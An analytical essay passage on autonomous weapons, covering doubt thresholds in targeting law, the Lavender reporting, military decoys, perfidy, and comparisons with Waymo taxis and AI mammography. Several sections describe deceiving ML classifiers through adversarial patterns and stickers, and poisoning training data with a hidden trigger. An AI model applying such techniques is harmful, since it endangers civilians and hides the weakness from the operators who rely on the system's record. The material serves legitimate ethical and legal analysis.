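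### What the law requires when there is doubt

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants. If there is doubt about a person, Article 50(1) requires them to consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilians. Arthur van Coller explains in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from West Point's Lieber Institute that the diplomats dropped the word "presume" from the rule about people so that ordinary soldiers would understand it. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty adds that soldiers should not attack a person whose status is in doubt until they have more information.

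The United States never joined this treaty. Its 2015 Law of War Manual said that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, contained no presumption that a person is a civilian. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that the law protects people and objects from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* says the law still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance".

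These rules do not set a numerical threshold. Brian Cox, a former soldier and military lawyer, complains in the Lieber Institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that the new manual gives no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. He also thinks that some doubt almost always exists in targeting. If any doubt were enough to protect someone, the threshold would be 1 and soldiers could hardly attack anybody. Britain protects people only when the doubt is "substantial", which suggests a lower threshold but doesn't specify it. In another Lieber Institute post, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham quote Red Cross guidance that the standard depends partly on the urgency of the situation and on the harm a mistake would do to the attacking forces or to protected people. These two harms are roughly B and H, but the guidance doesn't explain how to weigh them.

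A soldier can act on a word like "doubt" without translating it into a probability, but software that fires on a score needs a number. States have not set that number in law, so whoever programs the software chooses it. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* criticises the habit of treating certainty as a single threshold. For a weapon, though, a fixed threshold has the advantage that a lawyer can read it and object to it before the attack, which nobody can do with a gunner's hunch. Scores are also easy to misread, because a score of 0.91 means a 91 per cent chance of being right only if the engineers have checked the scores against people like those the weapon will meet, and a new war may well bring different clothes, vehicles and behaviour.

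### How sure a soldier must be

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues against the view that the required certainty simply depends on a balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Suppose that an enemy fighter, if missed, will kill 20 soldiers, and that each soldier's life counts as much as a civilian's. Under the threshold formula, soldiers then need only a 1/21 probability, or about 0.05, that a man is a fighter, so they may shoot someone who is almost certainly a civilian. Haque thinks such results refute the balancing view.

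Under the minimum standard he proposes, soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone they believe to be a civilian or do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much is at stake. Beyond that minimum, the required certainty depends on how bad each mistake would be, with killing treated as worse than letting die. Except in rare cases, soldiers need conclusive reason to believe that a person who poses no immediate threat is a combatant before they carry out a targeted killing. They must also take whatever risks are necessary to reach the required certainty, or else hold their fire.

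An army ought to require more certainty before firing when it uses machines instead of soldiers. If a drone waits for a better look, the army may lose only the drone rather than a soldier. Suppose this reduces the harm of missing a combatant from 1 to 0.1, while the harm of wrongly killing a civilian stays at 10. The required probability that the target is a combatant then rises from 0.91 to 0.99. These weapons are often defended on the grounds that they keep soldiers out of danger, but that is also a reason to let them fire less readily. The reason is weaker when the missed combatant would go on to attack a village.

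When a weapon selects the target, it is not obvious who would hold Haque's "reasonable belief", since the commander may have no beliefs about the particular person being attacked. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) objects to relying on beliefs for other reasons, and replaces Haque's minimum standard with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not to be a combatant. Engineers could easily program this standard. But an army that always fired at a probability just above 0.5 would kill almost as many civilians as combatants, so the standard should be treated only as a minimum.

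Another possibility is to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, as criminal courts do. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, thinks this approach to killing faces insurmountable obstacles. One difficulty is that a standard of 0.95 would apply equally to a man firing into a crowd and to a cook asleep in a barracks. Another is that a hundred attacks that each met it exactly would be expected to kill five civilians, which matters a good deal for weapons that an army can launch in their thousands.

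Lazar prefers to weigh outcomes by their probability, as the threshold formula does. In *Duty and Doubt* he argues that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, have no good reason to avoid this method.

Lazar's view of risk makes the formula harder to use, however. *Risky Killing* describes a case in which a sniper is shooting people at a rally and Allie sees a man, Bruce, on top of a nearby building. In one version, he seems to be aiming a rifle, a radio report places the shots there, and she is 99 per cent sure that he is the sniper. In another, she can barely see him and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he is the sniper. She kills him in both versions, but he is innocent. Lazar thinks she wrongs him more gravely in the second because she shows less respect for him and leaves his survival more to luck. He also holds that the wrong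 grows faster and faster as innocence becomes more likely.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the standard formula works only if the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability. If Lazar is right, H gets larger as the evidence gets weaker, so weak evidence counts against an attack twice, and an army cannot use a fixed ratio of ten. Lazar argues that the risk matters even though Bruce dies in both versions, because Bruce could have complained about it had he survived, and it would be odd if dying took that complaint away. Lazar thinks what matters is the probability that some innocent person will die, whether or not Allie knows who Bruce is, so the argument can also apply to a programmer who sets a threshold for people she will never see.

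### The Lavender figure

There is little public evidence about the error rates of military targeting software. The best-known figure comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published in the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used a program of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. +972 shared their accounts with the *Guardian* (Fortune, 2024), so the *Guardian*'s report is not independent of +972's.

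The officers said the army knew that the program made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* puts the number of potential targets at 37,000. In Abraham's account, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

The Israeli military disputes this account of the human role, saying that the program's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover adds that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. On either account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each strike. But if the sources are right about the 20 seconds, the human check was a very poor second test. Most people on the list were presumably men, so looking for women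 would have removed hardly any mistakes.

The 10 per cent figure could mean several things. If one marked person in ten was not a militant, the average person on the list had a 0.9 probability of being one, slightly below the 0.91 that a ratio of ten requires. About 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake, although the army did not attack everyone on it. But if the program scored all of Gaza's roughly two million people, those mistakes affected fewer than one civilian in 500, and an engineer could truthfully call the program very accurate. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. According to Longreads, the program sometimes marked people only loosely connected to an armed group, and some of them may legally have been civilians.

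### Divided costs in medicine and on the road

The harms and benefits of medical screening can fall on different patients. The ten needless treatments in the earlier example are cases of overdiagnosis. The ten patients had tumours that would never have harmed them, so another look at the scan would not have helped. They were harmed by a programme that saved somebody else, though screening was in their interest when it was offered and each of them could have declined it. A screening programme usually sets one cutoff for everybody, so a woman who dreads surgery can't choose her own, but she can still refuse the operation.

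When care is scarce, false positives and false negatives more clearly harm different people. Suppose that a hospital has one free intensive care bed, and software estimates who needs it most. If the bed goes to a man who would have recovered on an ordinary ward, another patient may die. The man would probably prefer a low threshold for his own admission, but the hospital has no reason to let him set it. Isolating people who may have an infectious disease is even closer to targeting, because a false positive confines a healthy person and a false negative leaves an infected person free to infect others. But confinement, unlike killing, can end when a later test shows that the person is healthy.

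A driverless car has to decide whether to brake for something that may be a pedestrian or a plastic bag. If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as braking for a bag, the car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above a threshold of 1/1,001. Needless braking jolts the passengers and may cause the car behind to run into them. False alarms therefore mostly harm people in the two cars, while missed detections harm pedestrians. The company that sets the threshold hears often from annoyed passengers and hardly ever from pedestrians who were nearly hit. In the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, the software delayed hard braking for a second while it checked for danger, and US investigators found that the delay was there because of worries about false alarms.

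With both weapons and cars, false alarms and missed detections can harm different people, so this does not by itself distinguish them. One difference is that when identification is uncertain, a car's cautious choice is usually to act, for example by braking, whereas a weapon that acts kills someone. A taxi that brakes for a bag or a drone that does not fire on a farmer may inconvenience or endanger others, but neither has killed the person it might have misidentified.

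### Setting the threshold for the other side

When an army sets the threshold at which its weapons fire, it weighs its own soldiers' lives against those of foreign civilians. If it accepts more false positives, foreign civilians die, and if it accepts more false negatives, its own soldiers may die. A driverless taxi company also has an interest in where its threshold is set, but its engineers may be pedestrians on the same streets, and the city can take away its licence.

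An army is also likely to know more about the combatants it misses than about the civilians it kills by mistake. Missed combatants shoot back, and armies count their own dead carefully. A hospital learns about most of its false positives from the second test, but an attacker may never find out that a target was a civilian. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. According to Just Security, they found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, and that in many cases flawed or outdated intelligence seemed to have confused civilians with combatants. People chose those targets, but engineers who tuned a weapon on the coalition's records would have counted many dead civilians as successes.

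Checking targets also costs the attacker money. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that in early 2025 US Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its staff working to reduce civilian deaths, and warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, left only a handful of people in the whole programme. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 168 civilians. The Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos*, an opinion piece, cites reporting that the school was misidentified because of outdated intelligence, although maps clearly labelled it. It is not known whether a larger staff would have caught the mistake.

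When an army fights in its own country, there is less separation between the people who choose how it targets and the people harmed by its errors. If Ukraine used autonomous weapons in a Ukrainian town, the civilians hit by mistake and the civilians later killed by a Russian unit the weapons had missed would often be fellow citizens, and their parliament could debate the trade-off between the two kinds of death. A national screening programme is somewhat similar, except that people can decline to be screened. The inhabitants of a foreign town have no vote in the attacking country, and its courts will rarely let them ask how many of them its army was prepared to kill by mistake for each combatant it hit.

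## Opponents who try to deceive the sensors

Whoever sets a weapon's threshold relies on measured error rates, and the enemy has good reason to change them. Driverless cars and medical software also make mistakes, but usually nobody is trying to cause them. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, mentions this difference in a footnote and denies that it matters to his parity argument. He borrows the distinction between friendly and hostile environments from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. In a friendly environment people try to make their signals clear, as drivers do when they indicate before turning, whereas camouflage and mimicry are ordinary tactics on a battlefield.

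A hostile environment contains someone who gains from the software's mistakes and can alter what its sensors detect. An environment can be difficult without being hostile. Fog, for example, hides pedestrians from a car's cameras, but it doesn't change in response to better cameras.

Difficult environments cause plenty of trouble. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorted California's 2023 self-driving car crashes by cause. In half of them, another vehicle hit the car from behind after it braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that wasn't there. Some of these cars may instead have braked for a good reason and been hit by an inattentive driver. A third of the crashes followed an unexpected action by another road user. According to Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who is now an engineering professor, developers anticipated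 neither kind of crash and discovered both only on real streets. If shadows cause some of the false alarms, as some evidence suggests, engineers can collect examples of shadows, retrain the software and expect the improvement to last.

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) warned that autonomous systems will not always perform in use as they did in tests, and that some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. UNIDIR (2021) counts the adversarial nature of conflict among the reasons.

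### Ten vehicles and ninety decoys

Suppose engineers test a detector on 100 real military vehicles and 100 decoys. It finds 90 of the vehicles and wrongly accepts 50 of the decoys, so 64 per cent of what it marks is real (90 out of 140). The enemy then parks 10 real vehicles among 90 decoys. The detector marks 9 vehicles and 45 decoys, so only 17 per cent of what it marks is real (9 out of 54), even though it still finds 90 per cent of the vehicles and accepts half of the decoys, as it did in the test.

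If there are R real vehicles and D decoys, the real share of the targets is

0.9R / (0.9R + 0.5D).

The engineers measured the rates of 0.9 and 0.5, but the enemy chooses D, the number of decoys. The same arithmetic explains why most of the people a system flags in a peaceful town are civilians, though nobody adds civilians to the town to defeat the system.

An enemy can undo the gains from better software. Suppose a detector marks 9 of 10 real vehicles and 45 of 90 decoys, so one in six of its targets is real. If the engineers cut the share of decoys it accepts from 50 to 10 per cent, it marks 9 vehicles and 9 decoys, and half its targets are real. The enemy can restore the old result by setting out 450 decoys instead of 90. He may also discover which decoys the detector accepts and build only those. If it accepts nine tenths of them, 90 decoys produce 81 false targets and the real share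 falls to 10 per cent. He can also use camouflage to lower the share of real vehicles the detector finds. Fog might lower that share too, but it does not adapt to the engineers' improvements.

Decoys are also cheap. If a missile costs $100,000, destroying the nine vehicles costs $900,000 without decoys and $5.4 million if the army fires at everything the detector marks. At $500 each, the 90 decoys cost the enemy $45,000.

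An army that hits an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a missile but wrongs nobody. The moral problem begins when the decoy stands near people, or when fighters disguise themselves as civilians and their vehicles as civilian ones.

### What armies have done

New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) defines deception as deliberately misleading an enemy into acting in ways that serve your own goals. Finabel (2025), a European military organisation, recounts that before the Normandy landings in 1944 the Allies set out inflatable tanks, dummy landing craft and fake aircraft in south-east England so that the Germans would expect an invasion at Calais.

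Russia now uses inflatable jets, tanks and missile launchers made in China. Some replica aircraft cost a few hundred dollars, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), and Ukraine uses wooden replicas. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* adds that manufacturers advertise models that imitate the heat and radar signatures of real equipment. Both articles rely on one investigation by the *Daily Telegraph*, and the claims about signatures come from sales material.

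Russia sends unarmed decoy drones alongside armed ones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) explains that a special lens gives the decoys a radar signature close to that of an armed drone, and cites media reports that decoys have made up half of some swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* (Griessel, 2026) describes a similar American device that causes enemy radar to track aircraft that don't exist.

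These tricks work on radar and on people, and most are older than machine learning. There is much less evidence about whether they work on software that picks targets from camera images. In November 2026 UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported that Russian troops were putting uniformed mannequins beside roads in occupied Ukraine, probably to draw drones that identify targets by machine vision. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether this works. Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports the same story with a picture credited to the Ukrainian monitoring channel that UNN cites, so it adds little independent support. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, proposes deceiving automated classifiers but says he has not seen it done.

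Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed in 2017. People saw a turtle, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty, even when the researchers turned it round. According to Kwik, a human observer is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard than in sunshine, while a classifier may identify the tractor correctly in a blizzard but misidentify it because of a bumper sticker.

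*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) treats such deception as a reason to keep a person in control as a "fail-safe", since no human operator would mistake a school bus for an ostrich. This is a good argument when a sticker fools the software, but a weaker one when the decoy is an inflatable tank, which looks like a tank to a person too. People can also be very easy to deceive. Maurin once pretended on the radio to be calling for help from a trench, and within two minutes the Russians who secretly held it came out to look.

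Tricks that deceive people may also be more common than those designed to deceive software. RAND, an American research institute, concluded that patterns engineered to hide objects from software pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. Making them requires detailed knowledge of the software, and cheaper, more effective methods are often available.

### Lawful tricks and forbidden ones

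The law of war allows most deception. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, published by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre that works with NATO, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful "ruses". An inflatable tank is a ruse, and a mannequin in uniform presumably is too.

Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by perfidy. A fighter commits perfidy when he leads his opponent to believe that the law protects one of them from the other, intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian can be perfidy. A sniper in a bush deceives the enemy about where he is, whereas a soldier who raises his hands and then opens fire exploits the enemy's willingness to obey the law. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* states that the ban is meant to keep the law's protections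 from eroding. If raised hands often conceal an attack, soldiers will start shooting people who raise their hands.

By April 2010, 169 states had joined the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). States disagree mainly about capture. Under the American manual, it may be lawful to win an enemy's trust in this way to capture him. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes only treacherous killing and wounding a crime, as Case Matrix Network explains.

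Article 37 has a gap where uncrewed weapons are concerned. A soldier who pretends to surrender to a drone and then shoots it down has apparently not broken the article, because he has not killed, injured or captured anyone. However, Article 38 separately forbids misusing the white flag and the red cross.

Kwik considers a soldier who wears a pattern that makes enemy software classify him as a civilian or a Red Cross worker, and so gets close enough to kill someone. Kwik prefers the view that this is not perfidy, because perfidy betrays confidence, which only a human being can have, and a machine just executes its program. The purpose of the ban on perfidy suggests the opposite. An army that keeps losing soldiers to this trick will program its weapons to ignore the label, and real civilians and Red Cross workers will then lose their protection.

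Fighters can endanger civilians even without a pattern engineered to fool the sensors. When they wear uniforms, a weapon can use the uniforms to identify them. Once they change into ordinary clothes, the army must either hold its fire, which puts its own soldiers in more danger, or attack on weaker signs, such as a long object in someone's hand, and risk killing a farmer who is carrying a shovel.

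Engineered deception could endanger civilians more directly. Kwik imagines one side causing the other's weapon to classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, drawing fire away from its own soldiers and onto the shoppers. He also cites the Second World War, when the British sent Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods, presumably to divert the bombs from military targets.

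Under the *Oslo Manual*, which international experts published in 2020, someone who deceives a weapon's sensors has an attacker's duties if he means the weapon to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately, but apparently not if he only foresees that it will. Kwik would also give him those duties when the harm is foreseeable, because the army that launched the weapon often cannot detect the trick in time. On either view, that army must still do what it can to keep its weapons reliable and protect civilians, even if the enemy breaks the rules.

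### Does everyone want civilians told apart?

Dombrovszki replies that deception does not affect the important distinction, the one between combatants and civilians, because everyone has an interest in making it. An army that hides its tanks still wants the enemy to spare its towns. This reply is somewhat persuasive for weapons that attack only tanks, because neither side normally gains if a weapon mistakes a family car for a tank.

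But that interest extends only to false positives, which most governments want to prevent, at least among their own people. A false negative may save a combatant's life.

Guerrillas rely on recognition software failing to identify them as fighters. Dombrovszki lists them among the hard cases for such software, but he compares the problem to the difficulty a car has in reading a police officer's hand signals. Unlike the officer, who wants the car to stop, the guerrilla is trying to mislead the weapon. According to Case Matrix Network, Nigeria's Supreme Court held in a case reported in 1972 that rebels must not pretend to be civilians during military operations. Article 44 of the first Additional Protocol is more lenient in one respect. A fighter who cannot distinguish himself from civilians keeps his combatant status if he carries his weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy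 can see him deploying for an attack. The protocol therefore lets some fighters look like civilians much of the time.

Guerrillas may gain when a weapon mistakes civilians for fighters. Kwik points out that if someone fooled an army's gun turret into shooting villagers, the army might have to withdraw a fleet of working weapons, and the local population might turn against the army.

A commander who stores ammunition under a block of flats to deter an attack needs the enemy to recognise the residents as civilians and to care about them. As Dombrovszki says, he wants the distinction between civilians and fighters to work so that he can take advantage of it. Using human shields is illegal, but a weapon that reliably called off its attack when it detected too many civilians would make the crime more effective. Kwik describes a commander who makes the weapon detect dozens of people on an empty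 roof. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because nobody is in danger. Yet an army that fell for it might program its weapons to give less weight to people on roofs, which could endanger civilians who really are on one.

Feigned surrender also works only if the enemy recognises the signal. Dombrovszki could point out that, over a whole war, both armies are better off if soldiers raise their hands only to surrender. But a soldier who expects to die in the next minute may care more about surviving it, which is one reason the law forbids feigned surrender instead of relying on the common interest.

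Dombrovszki also argues that moral theories about these weapons should assume that people generally follow the rules. This doesn't solve the problem with his reply, because the Protocol allows camouflage and decoys, so an opponent who obeys it may still try to mislead the sensors. The reply works best in militarised zones with hardly any civilians, where Dombrovszki expects autonomous weapons to operate, but the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was not in such a zone.

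### Deceiving cars and medical software

A second defence of the parity argument is that people deceive civilian machines too. Dombrovszki notes that hackers could attack cars, medical diagnosis systems and whole "smart cities", where security isn't always a priority. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign in ways that people could hardly see, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit. In 2019 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel added tumours to some lung scans and removed them from others, misleading experienced radiologists as well as software.

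Criminals seem hardly ever to have hurt anyone by deceiving automated cars or medical systems. Few people gain anything from a stranger's crash or false diagnosis. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could simply take down a stop sign, which would endanger human drivers as well. Tampering with signs or medical records is also a crime almost everywhere, so victims can expect help from the police.

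Less malicious interference is more common. In 2023 activists in San Francisco repeatedly immobilised driverless taxis as a protest by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This took no money or expertise, and it was fairly harmless because a taxi can usually just stop when something interferes with its sensors.

Billing fraud is a better parallel to war, because organised groups commit it constantly and for large sums, and they can learn which claims an insurer's software rejects and alter the next batch. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against 324 people over alleged health-care frauds of about $14.6 billion. An insurer, however, can ask the patient whether the treatment took place, delay payment, recover money it has paid and go to court. If the software is wrong, the insurer usually loses only money. Patients are in more danger when the fraud involves giving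 them treatment they don't need, or when someone fakes pain to get opioids from a human or automated prescriber.

States sometimes deceive civilian machines. In 2024 Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month because of interference with satellite navigation, which Estonian officials blamed on Russia. The interference used military resources, and the airline could not get help from the police. But the pilots turned back safely, and flights resumed after the airport introduced a way to land without satellite signals. This example supports the parity claim least, because the danger came from a government's military activity rather than from anything typical of aviation.

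Civilian systems also face deliberate deception, and insurers at least have to design for it. But anyone who alters a road sign risks prison, whereas soldiers can legally set out inflatable tanks that their government has bought as decoys. Carmakers can therefore reasonably treat deception as rare and rely partly on the courts to prevent it, while weapon makers have to expect it whenever an army uses their weapon against a competent enemy.

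### Gaining trust when someone is working against it

A self-driving taxi company earns trust largely by driving. Its engineers study each crash and change the software, and its record improves over millions of miles. Cummings considers this exposure to real streets pivotal, and she wants states to build physical test ranges for military AI because simulations may never reveal hidden faults. This is good advice for handling dust, glare and broken roads, but she doesn't discuss opponents who deliberately cause faults.

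A long record of use is much weaker evidence of a weapon's reliability against such opponents, whatever it may be worth for cars. It covers only the tricks that the enemy has tried so far. The enemy can also learn about the weapon from its use, since some drones crash without exploding. Ukraine, for example, can work out what to hide and what to imitate from the code that investigators found in the Russian drones. Kwik describes how an opponent could corrupt a system's training data so that the system works normally until it meets a trigger the opponent has chosen. Such a weapon could have a spotless record until the trigger appeared.

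Cummings says that sharing accident reports was key to making automation safe in civil aviation in the 1990s. The practice doesn't carry over to weapons, because an army that published their failures would show the enemy what to try next. If the army keeps the failures secret, outsiders have to take its word that the weapons work.

Armies can still learn from experience, but the benefit may not last. Maurin thinks a decoy may work best when the enemy first encounters it, because software trained on confirmed fakes will label those types as fake. Each side then gets a temporary lead, and the side that updates faster has the advantage.

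Tests remain useful for things the enemy can't easily influence, such as whether the warhead hits its aim point. Limits that don't depend on recognising anything also remain useful. The Red Cross recommends restricting how long autonomous weapons operate and over what area, according to Amoroso and colleagues. A weapon that switches itself off after 20 minutes will do so however the enemy has disguised his buildings. A geographical limit is less secure, because jamming can make a drone miscalculate its position.

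Armies can also pay people to try to fool their systems, as banks pay experts to try to break into their computers. Scott-Hayward (2022), in *Securing AI-Based Security Systems*, strongly recommends adding examples designed to fool a system to its training data, but found that developers did this only ad hoc. RAND suggests combining different sensors, so that a fake tank has to match a real one's heat and radar reflection as well as its appearance. The Chinese manufacturers already claim to sell replicas with some of these features.

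If an army hires people to try to fool its weapon and they succeed, it knows the weapon has a weakness. If they fail, it knows only that they didn't find a trick that works in the time they had, and the real enemy will have longer to look. Passing the test is therefore better evidence for a weapon that the army uses for 20 minutes against tanks in open country, where a mistake will probably waste a missile, than for one that it leaves searching a town for months.

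## Whether "safer than a human" justifies weapons as it may justify cars

People defend driverless taxis, diagnostic software and autonomous weapons with much the same argument. They say the machine makes fewer harmful mistakes than the person who would otherwise do the job, that this is better for the people affected, and that we therefore may, or even must, use the machine.

The argument from safety should compare a machine with the person who would otherwise do the job, because a machine can be safer than the average person and still be worse than the one it replaces. The argument also assumes that somebody will do the job, so it does not justify the job itself, just as a surgeon's skill does not justify an unnecessary operation.

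### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest record. By the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares them with a human benchmark that it builds from police crash reports and mileage estimates for ordinary cars in the same places. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's taxis drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure, because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

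On this comparison, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the taxis have 0.67, or 82 per cent fewer. The taxis had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians and 9 with cyclists, compared with 93 and 65 predicted by the benchmark. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95 per cent rarer. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would probably have killed only three or four people over this distance.

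Journal reviewers have checked the method, most recently for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Over that distance, the cars had 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injuries, according to Semafor's *Waymo’s driverless vehicles outperform humans on safety* (2025). The newer figures use the same method but are the company's own.

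The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The institute's researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the roughly 200 expected of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer. The reduction in all crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin the taxis did 4 per cent worse than people, though on a small sample. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and no other company publishes its own. The evidence therefore covers only Waymo, in cities with hardly any snow.

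Some of the advantage comes from empty seats, which do reduce injuries, rather than from better driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that covers every company reporting to the federal regulator, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the 167 driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, against 66 per cent of the human crashes. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure is 44 per cent, so empty seats account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty seats can't explain the pedestrian figures, since a pedestrian is outside the car either way.

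Jang also shows why it matters that the companies write the crash reports themselves. They ticked the box for a deployed airbag in 112 of the crashes, but in at least 20 of these they left the airbag out of the written account.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The company says it can't calculate a rate for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive, and that no public data exist for human taxis. So we know that a Waymo is much safer than the average driver on the same streets, but we know less about how it compares with the sober taxi driver the passenger would otherwise have hired. Counting the miles Waymo drives empty reduces its advantage over the average driver but doesn't remove it. Nearly half of its California miles are empty, so it drives about two miles to replace one mile with a passenger. At 18 per cent of the human rate, those two miles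 involve 36 per cent as many injury crashes as the mile they replace.

A good average safety record can also hide a repeated failure. On 9 November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo cars because they had kept passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the software, though the company reports no citations since March. In one case a car stopped and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on, and the worker wrongly answered no. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five other vehicles, evidently driven by people, passed the same bus. A parent can accept every figure above and still expect the company to keep its cars away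 from school buses until the cars stop for them.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Doctors can run randomised trials, which give better evidence than a benchmark. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results of the MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which software first scored each scan. One radiologist then read each lower-risk scan and two read each of the others, with the software marking suspicious areas, so a radiologist still took part in every case.

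The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 82 in the software group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that the new procedure was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they did, because the top of this range is below 1.20. They did not show that it was better, since the range includes 1. The university claims fewer missed cancers in its headline, but the expert panel behind *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the fall non-significant.

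Screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the software group and 5.0 in the other. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening catches. With 1.55 interval cancers per thousand, the software group's sensitivity was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent, against about 74 per cent in the other group. Most of that improvement comes from the extra cancers found rather than the fall in interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, finding them would raise sensitivity without benefiting the women who had them. The panel thinks most were worth finding, because they were small but invasive. False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 15 per thousand healthy women.

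MASAI therefore supports replacing two radiologists with one radiologist and a program, a change that also cut the reading work by 44 per cent, but it doesn't show that the program is safer than a radiologist. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women came closer to testing that. The software declared low-risk scans normal by itself, while two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, according to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that reading work fell by over 60 per cent, while cancers found rose by over 15 per cent and recalls by about 14 per cent. Because of the parallel reading, no woman had to depend on the software alone.

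### Arkin's robot soldier

In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that machines could fight more lawfully than people. He asks only that a weapon do better than the average soldier. A robot is never frightened, hungry, tired or angry about a dead friend, and it can hold its fire when in doubt because it has no life to protect. Arkin's design includes a component that stops the weapon from firing unless the attack satisfies the laws of war and the rules for the mission. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that a drone built this way would not have fired at the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in October 2015.

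Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey that the US Army's Surgeon General carried out in Iraq in 2006. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines said they had needlessly hit or kicked civilians or damaged their property. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. The survey also supports part of Arkin's explanation, since very angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat civilians.

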